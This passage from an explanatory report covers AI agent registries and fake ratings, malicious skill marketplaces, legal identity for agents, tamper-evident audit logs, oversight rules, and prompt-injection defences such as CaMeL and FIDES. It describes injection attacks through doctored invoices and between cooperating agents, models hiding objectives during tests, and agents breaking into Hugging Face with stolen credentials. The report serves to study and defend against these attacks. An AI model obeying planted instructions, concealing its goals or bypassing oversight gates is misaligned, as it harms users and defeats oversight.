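| Entries with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid description | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Entries with a valid description and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
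| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents (7 per cent) had a valid description with an address where another agent could try to reach them. Fewer may actually answer. The preprint's abstract calls these addresses live, but its list of findings says only that the descriptions include them.

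Many of the other entries look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of all agents. A count of 173,000 registered agents is therefore a poor guide to how many were operating.

The registries have grown since. The preprint *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with data to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains. It identifies two ways the count is inflated. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which the paper describes as consistent with people using throwaway wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each.

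A limit on registrations per address would stop the 54 busy addresses on Avalanche but not the throwaway wallets. Requiring each registrant to prove they are a distinct person would stop the throwaway wallets but not the busy addresses. Shen and colleagues also claim that registration fees would not work against the busy addresses. This seems doubtful, because a per-registration fee would cost one wallet with fifty agents as much as fifty wallets with one agent each.

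Neither team could measure the validation registry, which might provide the strongest evidence. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks they studied, and Shen and colleagues measured only the identity and reputation registries, the two with activity.

### What a rating is worth

ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner and operators from rating their own agent, but the rule covers only their known addresses, and they can create a new one for almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

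Reviewers also make up their own labels for the ratings. One might give QuoteCheck 99 for the percentage of time it is online, and another might give it 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so an average of the two numbers is meaningless. Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent.

A few ratings can change a score a lot. Suppose the assistant deals only with agents that average at least 90 out of 100, and QuoteCheck has a single rating of 85. One fake rating of 100 raises its average to 92.5. *AgentValve* (2026), a preprint on payments between agents, reports that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 on every blockchain measured.

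Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose behaviour looked coordinated, as it would if one person controlled many addresses. Some of the flags could be wrong, but even if half of the flags on Base were, more than 45 per cent of reviewers there would still be fake. Shen and colleagues found similar signs without using such flags. Their census counted 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain.

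Accepting ratings only from paying customers would make fake ratings more troublesome to produce, but perhaps not much more expensive. ERC-8004 already lets a reviewer attach a proof of payment, but an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and get the money back. Shen and colleagues found something similar in a separate system for payments between agents, where at least 42 per cent of the $103,687 in transfers recorded on 4 December 2025 was the same money passing from one address to the next.

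Scores also set no limit on how much an agent can spend. A score of 95 might be reasonable grounds for spending $20, but an agent could also use it to justify spending $20,000. *AgentValve* proposes a network in which participants extend limited amounts of trust to each other. An attacker could create a thousand fake agents that all vouch for one another, but this would not increase the amount of trust that honest agents had extended to the group. The assistant's daily cap is a cruder version of the same protection, since it limits the loss to $1,000 however good QuoteCheck's ratings are.

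### Malicious listings in skill marketplaces

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes programs, that teaches an agent to do a task. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a preprint, explains that the agent loads the instructions into its context and may run the programs with its own permissions. Marketplaces such as ClawHub let people publish and install skills. Each ClawHub listing shows previous versions, download counts, stars and a security scan summary, so users can easily treat ClawHub as a trust registry.

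Attackers exploited this in early 2026 in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. They gave malicious skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their downloads and ratings to push them up the listings. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account. Publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

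The published rates of malicious skills vary enormously:

- *SkillGate* (2026) puts the 1,184 skills at roughly 20 per cent of ClawHub's listings. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a figure from Cisco of more than 800, also roughly 20 per cent. The first pair of numbers implies about 5,900 listings and the second about 4,000, so the counts probably come from different dates or methods.
- A study of 98,380 skills from public registries, which *SKILLLITE* also cites, confirmed 157 as malicious by examining their behaviour. That is 0.16 per cent.
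- *Technical Report* (2026), on threats in agent skills, confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an old copy of ClawHub's listings. This figure includes duplicates, and the team did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so it cannot give a rate.
- *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8 per cent of skills on ClawHub, 23 per cent on Skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory.

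Much of the variation comes from what each team counted. The 0.16 per cent covers only skills that researchers confirmed as malicious, whereas a scanner's flag is only a suspicion. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites a finding that 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, but vulnerabilities are often unintentional.

A flag on ClawHub is therefore hard to interpret. If 20 per cent of its skills were malicious and the scanner caught them all, 43 per cent of flags would be correct. If only 0.16 per cent were malicious, about one flag in 290 would be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, as they do with permission prompts. According to *SkillProbe*, ClawHub scans skills after they are published, which gives an attacker some time before the scan finishes.

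These rates can't be applied to MCP servers, which have a separate registry with its own rules for publishers. Those rules might make bulk attacks harder, since an attacker needs a GitHub account and can't publish under another organisation's domain name. But neither requirement would reveal what a server's code does.

Stronger checks on publishers could still have limited ClawHavoc. Removing twelve accounts would have removed all 1,184 skills. If each account had required a verified person or company, the attackers would have had more trouble replacing them, and they might also have worried about being identified.

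### Registration so that someone can be sued

Even an accurate registry may leave an injured person with nobody to sue, because it connects an agent to a wallet or a website. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes connecting agents to a new kind of company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI agents would run the company and identifiable people would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

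The A-corp proposal has two aims. The first, called thin identity, is to connect every action by an AI to a responsible person. The second, called thick identity, is to separate AI agents into stable units that the law can reward or punish directly. A-corps should achieve the second aim, the argument goes, because agents need money and computing power, and those in charge of an A-corp would share control of these only with agents that have the same goals. This is a prediction from economic theory about agents that mostly don't exist yet. The case for thin identity is stronger because it relies on familiar tools, such as company registers and digital signatures.

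A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys. If QuoteCheck belonged to an A-corp, it would sign its offer with a key that the assistant's harness could check against the registry. The entry could also limit QuoteCheck's authority, for example to contracts worth up to $10,000 until the end of the year, so a contract for $15,000 would fail the check. By contrast, someone dealing with a company's employee today often has to guess how much authority the employee has.

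If QuoteCheck sold the user's address, she could sue the A-corp. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, as with an ordinary company, but a court could make them pay more if they had given it too little money or used it to hide fraud. The A-corp could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat any action taken under the A-corp's identity as the A-corp's own.

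Arbel and colleagues want registration eventually to become compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and they would require businesses to check it. Voluntary registration would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, because she never chose to deal with the AI. Some businesses would also prefer not to ask who they were dealing with. Under the proposal, a business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal penalties.

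**Privacy.** Arbel and colleagues compare the system to a credit card. The shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank reveals the customer's identity only if the law requires it. But they also describe A-corps as companies that "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", and if anyone can look up the owners, the shop can too. The government could solve this by keeping the owners' names in a restricted part of the registry. Even then, a permanent number would let a pharmacy, a bookshop and a travel agency combine their records of the same user's assistant, so people might need several numbers or numbers that change.

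Compulsory registration also gives power to whoever runs the registry. An official could refuse a politically unpopular developer or take months to approve a small one. Businesses that share liability might turn away any agent with an unusual record. Arbel and colleagues consider the cost of registering useful because it discourages people from creating thousands of A-corps, but a student with an experimental shopping agent would face the same cost. They respond to objections about treating AIs like people, deceptive AIs and the concentration of wealth, but not to this one. They mention a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would exempt most small projects.

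A criminal could hide his ownership of an A-corp by paying someone else to act as the owner, or by putting an ordinary shell company between himself and the A-corp. A signature check would still succeed because the registration was real, even though the named owner had no control and no money. The threat of prison may deter some people, but only if the registry checks owners carefully enough to catch them. Ordinary businesses could refuse to deal with an A-corp that had few assets, but a pedestrian injured by one would not have that choice, so compulsory insurance might help her more than a name in a registry.

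Intruders can use stolen credentials, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. If an intruder stole an A-corp's key, the intruder's purchases would pass the registry's check until someone revoked the key. Under a strict reading of the proposal, those purchases would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp would have to pay for them.

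## Audit records and what regulators ask of them

An A-corp that disputes a purchase needs a record of what its agents did, and the seller needs reason to believe that nobody has edited it. An ordinary log gives little assurance, because anyone who can write to it can usually change earlier entries. Three preprints from 2026 propose records that make later edits detectable, and two of them also let an outsider check past decisions.

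### A chain of three entries

A tamper-evident log stores with each entry a hash, which is a short number computed from a longer text. In a hash chain, each hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash.

Suppose a faulty gate lets the assistant exceed its $1,000 daily cap by paying the roofer $700 and then $400. The assistant then pays an electrician $250. To show how the chain works, we can use a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash, so its own hash is 21. For the second, 21 × 10 + 400 = 610, which leaves a remainder of 28.

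| Original entry | Stored hash | Entry after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer, $700 | 21 | Roofer, $700 | 21 |
| Roofer, $400 | 28 | Roofer, $300 | 25 |
| Electrician, $250 | 45 | Electrician, $250 | 15 |

Someone hides the breach by changing $400 to $300, so that the roofer's total is exactly $1,000. An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 25 for the second entry, but the log still has 28. If the culprit also changes 28 to 25, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose hash should now be 15 instead of 45. To make the log consistent, the culprit has to rewrite every hash from the second entry onward.

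A computer can do that in moments, so someone outside the company needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the company sends that hash, 45, to its auditor straight after the third payment, the auditor can later reject a rewritten log that ends in 15. The auditor can also detect missing entries at the end of the log. If someone deletes the third payment, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 28 rather than 45.

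Someone could easily change an entry without changing its toy hash. For example, a payment of $497 would also give the second entry a hash of 28. Real systems hash the whole entry, including the recipient and time, with a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Who holds the key

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a free governance toolkit called Know Your Agents. The toolkit keeps a separate hash chain for each run and mixes a secret key into every hash, so an intruder who can edit the database but lacks the key cannot rewrite the chain. In the paper's main example, a bank's agents produce 20 to 30 entries for one loan application, and changing the result of the sanctions check breaks the chain at the next entry.

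However, the company that runs the agents holds the single key, and anyone with the key can compute valid hashes for a false history. The company can therefore rewrite the record, although Quadri writes at one point that not even the operator can. Elsewhere Quadri assumes a trustworthy operator and leaves verification by several parties to future work. KYA's records might be good enough for a company investigating one of its own employees, but a customer suing that company has less reason to trust them.

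In a load test, 20 workers wrote to KYA at once, at about 1,800 operations a second, and every chain remained valid. Without some form of locking, two simultaneous entries could both follow the same earlier entry and split the chain. Quadri also ran 1,200 adversarial probes, such as attempts to plant instructions or extract data, and KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them (89 per cent). A flagged action still goes ahead, so this figure is the share of attacks KYA detected, and it may have stopped considerably fewer.

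### A receipt for each decision

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a gate that issues a signed receipt for every decision. The gate checks the permissions the user has delegated, a set of rules the user has signed, and the receiving site's description of the action, including whether anyone can reverse it, then applies the strictest of the three verdicts.

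Suppose the user's rules require her approval for any payment above $250, and the assistant proposes to pay the roofer $300. The delegated permissions allow the payment, but the rules call for a review, so the decision is "review". The receipt contains:

- the proposed action
- the identifier of the delegation
- the version and hash of the user's rules
- the version of the bank's description
- each verdict, the final decision and the need for human approval

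The assistant signs the receipt with its private key. AgentBound then signs the whole receipt, including the assistant's signature, so any later change to the request or the decision invalidates a signature.

An auditor needs the receipt, the public keys and the old versions of the rules. She checks the signatures, applies the recorded rules to the recorded action, and confirms that the decision is the same. She can do this without running the assistant or accessing the company's systems, but she has to accept the facts in the receipt. If it gives the roofer's total for the day as $0 instead of $700, she will repeat the gate's mistake. AgentBound creates the receipt as soon as it has evaluated the action, so the receipt is evidence of the decision but not of what the bank did next.

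For repeated tasks, the user signs a long-lived delegation that cannot be used to act directly. Before each run, AgentBound uses it to issue a short-lived permission linked to the latest version of the user's rules. If the user revoked the delegation on Wednesday, the assistant could not get a new permission for Friday's email to the accountant. Revoking it would stop the email only if the mail server required such a permission.

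Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not reported any results. They plan to measure the share of violations that get past the gate and the share of receipts that pass verification.

### Replaying a whole run

An AgentBound receipt lets an auditor replay one decision, while the design in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) is meant to let an auditor replay everything the agent did. The design, which Rhodes and Kang developed at the company AlphaBitCore, has four components. A planner, usually a language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each action and signs its decision. An effector carries out the permitted actions, and a recorder signs the events and chains them together.

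The record also includes a contract, which sets out the agent's permissions and when they expire, and a replay context. The context holds the versions of the model, policy and tools, along with the outside information that the agent received. A checking program then tests whether:

1. the run began under a valid contract that nobody had revoked
2. every action with an effect had an approval that covered it
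3. no effect followed from a denied action
4. the chain of entries is intact
5. the recorded versions and inputs match the replay context.

If the record passes all five tests, the gateway signs a certificate for the run.

A replay reads saved responses instead of contacting the bank, so it doesn't pay the roofer again. If the assistant checked its user's balance and nobody saved the bank's response, the replay cannot continue. The guarantee also holds only if the same inputs always produce the same next step. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the record would probably have to include the model's answers too. An auditor could then follow what happened after each answer, but she would not learn why the model gave it.

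Rhodes and Kang bypassed the gateway and replaced, reordered or deleted entries, running 10,000 trials of each attack. The checking program rejected every altered record and accepted every unaltered one. They concede that the design guarantees this result, since altering an entry breaks the chain. The trials did not include an attacker who could forge signatures.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, which was 66 per cent of the time for a single fast action but 4 per cent for a batch of 50. A compressed record of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of such records would take about 330 megabytes, but the saved inputs could add 10 to 100 times as much.

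### What a valid record does not prove

As long as the keys are safe, records like these can prove that nobody has changed an entry, that the entries are in their original order, and which version of a policy the gate applied. This could settle some disputes. Suppose the user signed version 4 of her rules, which bans payments to the roofer, an hour before the assistant paid him. A receipt that lists version 3 would prove that the gate had applied an outdated policy.

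Proving that the log is complete is much harder. If the assistant pays the roofer from a script that bypasses the gate, the log has no entry for the payment, but every hash and signature is still valid. Rhodes and Kang prove that their log is complete if only the effector holds the credentials needed to change anything and it must wait for the recorder's confirmation before each change. The first condition fails if even one of those credentials leaks.

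They also give an upper limit on the chance that a misleading record passes the checks. The limit is the sum of the risks of broken cryptography, unlogged actions, undeclared inputs and clock faults. The first risk is negligible, but they don't estimate the other three. If one run in a thousand contains an unlogged action, stronger cryptography won't make such runs rarer.

The log can also contain actions that never happened. The recorder logs each payment before the effector makes it, so if the effector crashes first, the log will list a payment that the bank never received. Logged content can also be false. A hash chain would have preserved, unchanged, the false tool outputs in the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

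A valid record doesn't show that the policy was sensible. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract permitting harmful actions will produce valid records of harm.

A valid signature also does not show that the agent did its work properly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer published by the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent that had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Every step of such a run could carry a valid signature, and the team discovered the mistake only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

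### What the official texts ask for

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three purposes for the logs. They must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the company that uses the system monitor its operation. These provisions don't mention hashes, signatures or replay, so a log that the company can edit might well satisfy them.

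Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A separate article requires companies that deploy these systems to assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Quadri's loan agents would probably count as high-risk, though an assistant that pays household bills probably wouldn't.

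It is unclear how detailed the evidence of oversight must be. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that an agent needs a recorded decision for every consequential action, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a data leak. It says the largest uncertainty deployers raise is whether assessors want evidence for each action, session or day. One reply argues that companies should also have to justify giving an agent that combination of permissions. These are forum users' opinions, and the post also promotes a tool for producing such records.

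Companies should also check any legal settings that come with their software. Quadri gives the AI Act's retention period as seven years in one place and ten in another. The Act, as passed in 2024, sets a minimum of six months for logs and requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is non-binding guidance. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand helped write it, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). It recommends starting with low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also recommends requiring human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent deletes critical records. ASIS International reports that the guidance calls monitoring and human oversight "not optional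 safeguards but essential prerequisites".

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. An audit record helps with review and auditing. It can also show which actions need reversing, but it can't recall an email or recover a payment.

Australia has a separate technical standard for its own government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs". Such logs could be less reliable than logs of actions. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

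In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity and authorisation for agents. Its guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to follow it. A common standard could still help auditors, who would otherwise need different tools for each vendor's records. Kaul and colleagues list a shared receipt format as future work.

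Some American companies already have binding duties to keep records. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has rules on supervision and record-keeping. Rhodes and Kang write that FINRA discussed how supervision and record-keeping apply to agents in a December 2025 report. They present their design as a way to help brokers meet such duties, but they don't report that FINRA has endorsed it.

### Giving people the means to oversee agents

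A law can require human oversight, but people can't provide it if the system doesn't give them the information and controls they need. Passi and Singh argue that users need to know what an agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. A pause button is of little use if users can't tell when to press it, but builders of the systems Passi and Singh studied concentrated on intervention because adding an approval prompt is easier than explaining what the agent has done.

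Complete logs can be too long for a supervisor to review. In one experiment that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while working together on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages would take about half an hour, so someone who supervised 20 such tasks a day would need ten hours for the reading alone.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an answer to see the steps that produced it, and showing them the few signs most likely to reveal a mistake. At the biology laboratory they studied, one task was to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions, so he could spot some errors at a glance. But the plot would still look right if the agent attached every label one video frame early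 or late.

The primer recommends that companies deploying agents decide in advance who can stop an agent or revoke its credentials, give those people time for the work, and secure a right to the vendor's logs before an incident. Without these arrangements, an employee may be blamed for a failure she had no real chance of preventing.

The evidence for these recommendations comes mainly from interviews and observation at a laboratory, and the primer doesn't measure how much the recommendations would improve detection. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports the underlying concern, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better with a clearer explanation of what each command would do.

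## The argument that added-on oversight gives only partial assurance

Some mistakes leave nothing unusual in the log for even an attentive supervisor to find. Suppose the user and the roofer agree by phone on $300 for new gutters, but his invoice a month later says $400. The assistant pays it, and the user loses $100. The roofer is an approved recipient, the payment is below the $1,000 daily cap, and the user has not revoked the assistant's access, so the payment complies with all three policies. The registry also correctly identifies the roofer's agent, and every signature in the log is valid.

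Some critics think that controls added to a finished agent will always leave gaps like this one. Their points combine into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A control outside the model receives the agent's actions but not its reasons for them.
2. The control can decide only what its rules can express or its judge can recognise.
3. The model's output carries nothing that shows it is correct.
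4. Therefore, an action that the control permits may still be wrong.

### Who holds these premises

The research firm Forrester makes the complaint about missing reasons in *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* It argues that most companies govern the systems around an agent, such as its credentials and tool calls, but the agent's reasoning can combine compliant actions into an outcome that breaks the policy. A company that buys its agent from a vendor may also be unable to inspect the agent's prompts, code or plans.

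*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper posted as a preprint in May, makes a related point about tests before release. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same record as a model without that objective, so the test can't prove that the objective is absent. The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the testers' observations don't support the developer's claim. It focuses on evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and says little about gates on tool calls. But a log of an agent's actions has the same weakness, because the log of an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity may so far match an honest agent's.

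Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a control can do without human oversight only if someone has formalised all the relevant systems and scenarios in advance. Engineers routinely do this for fuel injector pumps, but nobody has done it for household bills, and none of the assistant's policies mentions prices agreed by phone.

An agent's output doesn't show on its own whether it is correct. For example, the call `transfer(to="Hill Roofing", amount=400)` looks the same whether the agreed price was $300 or $400. The evidence for this limit is mostly everyday experience with language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy.

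Tuan and Sanyal (2026) give a real example of the conclusion in their preprint *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode (alongside the bank's normal process). It handled 27 customer applications correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent was supposed to search the list, so a gate on its actions would have had nothing to block.

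The proposed remedy is to test agents before release on scenarios that software generates from a structured description of the regulations. The scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for a common alternative, so more than half still went untested.

### Which premise does the work

Forrester offers five tests in which every action complies but the outcome is still bad. The last column below is an assessment of what a control would need to catch each bad outcome.

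| Compliant actions | Outcome | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Five $1,000 transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction | A $5,000 payment | A running total |
| 200 permitted lookups of customer records | A bulk export that nobody authorised | A count of records |
| Five agents each contact a customer once in a day | Five messages under a limit of one | A count that the agents share |
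| An agent asks a manager to approve a supplier, but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed audit | An approval based on incomplete facts | Another source of facts about the supplier |
| An agent asked for the cheapest compliant host recommends one that is faster to set up | A price 40 per cent higher | A comparison with the original request |

Forrester describes these cases as unsolved, but a gate that records past actions can catch the transfers, lookups and repeated messages by counting them, without access to the agent's reasoning. The assistant's daily cap would stop the second $1,000 transfer to the same recipient. Forrester itself describes a vendor's product that links each payment to an invoice number and accepts only one payment per invoice.

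The supplier and web host cases are harder because someone has to decide which facts matter. Access to the agent's reasoning might help if the agent left out the lawsuit on purpose. It would not help with the gutters, where the agent would probably have reasoned, honestly but mistakenly, that the invoice was for $400 and the user wanted it paid. For ordinary errors, the limit on what rules and judges can decide matters much more than the lack of access to the agent's reasoning, which matters most when an agent conceals what it is trying to do.

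### How CaMeL builds the check into the agent

If added controls have these limits, one response is to design the agent so that some mistakes can't happen. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The preprint *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes CaMeL, which changes how the agent is built, from a monitor, which changes how it is watched.

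CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. It would handle the request "Pay the roofer's invoice and send my accountant a copy" roughly as follows.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails or invoices. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = find_latest_invoice("Hill Roofing")
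amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
transfer(to="Hill Roofing", amount=amount)
send_email(to=accountant, attachment=invoice)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the invoice under the name `invoice`. It attaches tags that record where the invoice came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. The interpreter tags the amount as derived from the invoice.
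4. Before the transfer and the email, the interpreter applies a policy to the tool, its arguments and their tags. It then allows or denies the call. A company can also have it ask the user.

Suppose the doctored invoice contains an instruction for the assistant to forward last month's bank statements. Only the quarantined model reads that text, and it cannot send anything. The privileged model wrote the plan before the invoice was opened, and the plan has no step for forwarding statements. CaMeL therefore prevents the attack without needing to recognise it.

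The text might still cause the quarantined model to return $900 instead of $400. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that his earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, was open to this kind of attack. An attacker could replace the address the agent was going to send a document to. With tags, a policy can refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

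A similar policy works poorly for amounts, because the amount always comes from the invoice. If the policy rejects amounts from untrusted documents, the user has to approve every bill. If it accepts them, the assistant pays $400 for the gutters. The tags show where the number came from, which helps against attackers, but they don't show whether the number is right.

CaMeL also still contains a gate, since the interpreter checks each tool call against policies that a person wrote. Willison quotes the CaMeL team's concession that users must specify and maintain these policies, and that approval fatigue remains a problem. The design adds the restriction that only steps in the plan can reach the gate.

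### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. In later tests, CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks, but its task performance was worse than the survey reports.

*SecureClaw* (2026), a preprint on a rival system, reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison and had an interest in the result, so 29 may be too low. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on an extension of CaMeL, reports that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model.

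The paper's breakdown helps explain the losses. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and the extended version carried out a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A better planning model might fix those. In another 17, both blocked the plan for breaking a policy, even though the runs contained no attacks. A better model would help less with these because the policies are strict.

Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", a planner that can't read the list can't plan the work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this tradeoff. Their designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Forrester makes the same point more harshly, saying that when a product takes planning away from the agent, what remains is "a glorified function call".

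Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another difficult case, because they normally look at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add steps, but could still use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch already in the plan.

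### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL. It labels each piece of data separately for confidentiality and for integrity, which here means trustworthiness. It hides untrusted tool results from the planner but lets the planner open them when necessary. If the planner reads an untrusted to-do list, for example, FIDES treats everything the planner does next as untrusted, and its policies can block consequential actions.

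With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks got through when the policies were switched off, which means that much of the security came from the policies rather than from hiding data. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length.

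Labels can spread until they stop being informative, as with AgentLoupe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a preprint, calls this label explosion. It adds that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, and that conservative rules can stop them from doing so.

FIDES also erases its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026), a preprint on agent memory. If the assistant saved a summary of a doctored invoice on Monday, it might retrieve the summary on Tuesday without its warning label. *SPA* (2026), another preprint, describes a design for agents that persist between requests. In this design, every plan must pass a label check before it runs.

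### When one secure agent hires another

The preprint *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other instructions. In the experiment, one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent, and all three used CaMeL. The task was to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

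The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which was untrusted data, into its request to the notification agent, and that agent trusted the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner therefore followed the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a new version that sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues had already shown that an attack aimed at the boundary between agents could succeed, so an attacker who knows about the boundary might succeed much more often than the 0.2 per cent average. The guarantee of a built-in design, like that of a gate, depends on complete coverage.

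### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, takes advantage of the fact that CaMeL writes its plan in advance. It turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take. A model checker, which is a program that searches such diagrams for violations, then tests the plan against the rules before any tool runs. One rule reads:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

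"AG" means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planner uses that path to write a new plan.

With a complete plan, CaMeLoT can check rules that no gate that looks at one step at a time can enforce, such as requiring a confirmation after every payment. The checker can verify that every path from a payment leads to a confirmation step, but it can't guarantee that the roofer will reply or that the bank's server will stay up.

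In a test with seven faulty plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose faults that lie beyond CaMeL's rules, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can express but does not measure how often it would help. They acknowledge that a plan can satisfy every security policy and still fail to do what the user asked. They partly address this by having a language model extract requirements from the request, such as "pay the invoice before emailing the copy", and checking those too. This would still miss a requirement the user never mentioned, such as the $300 price.

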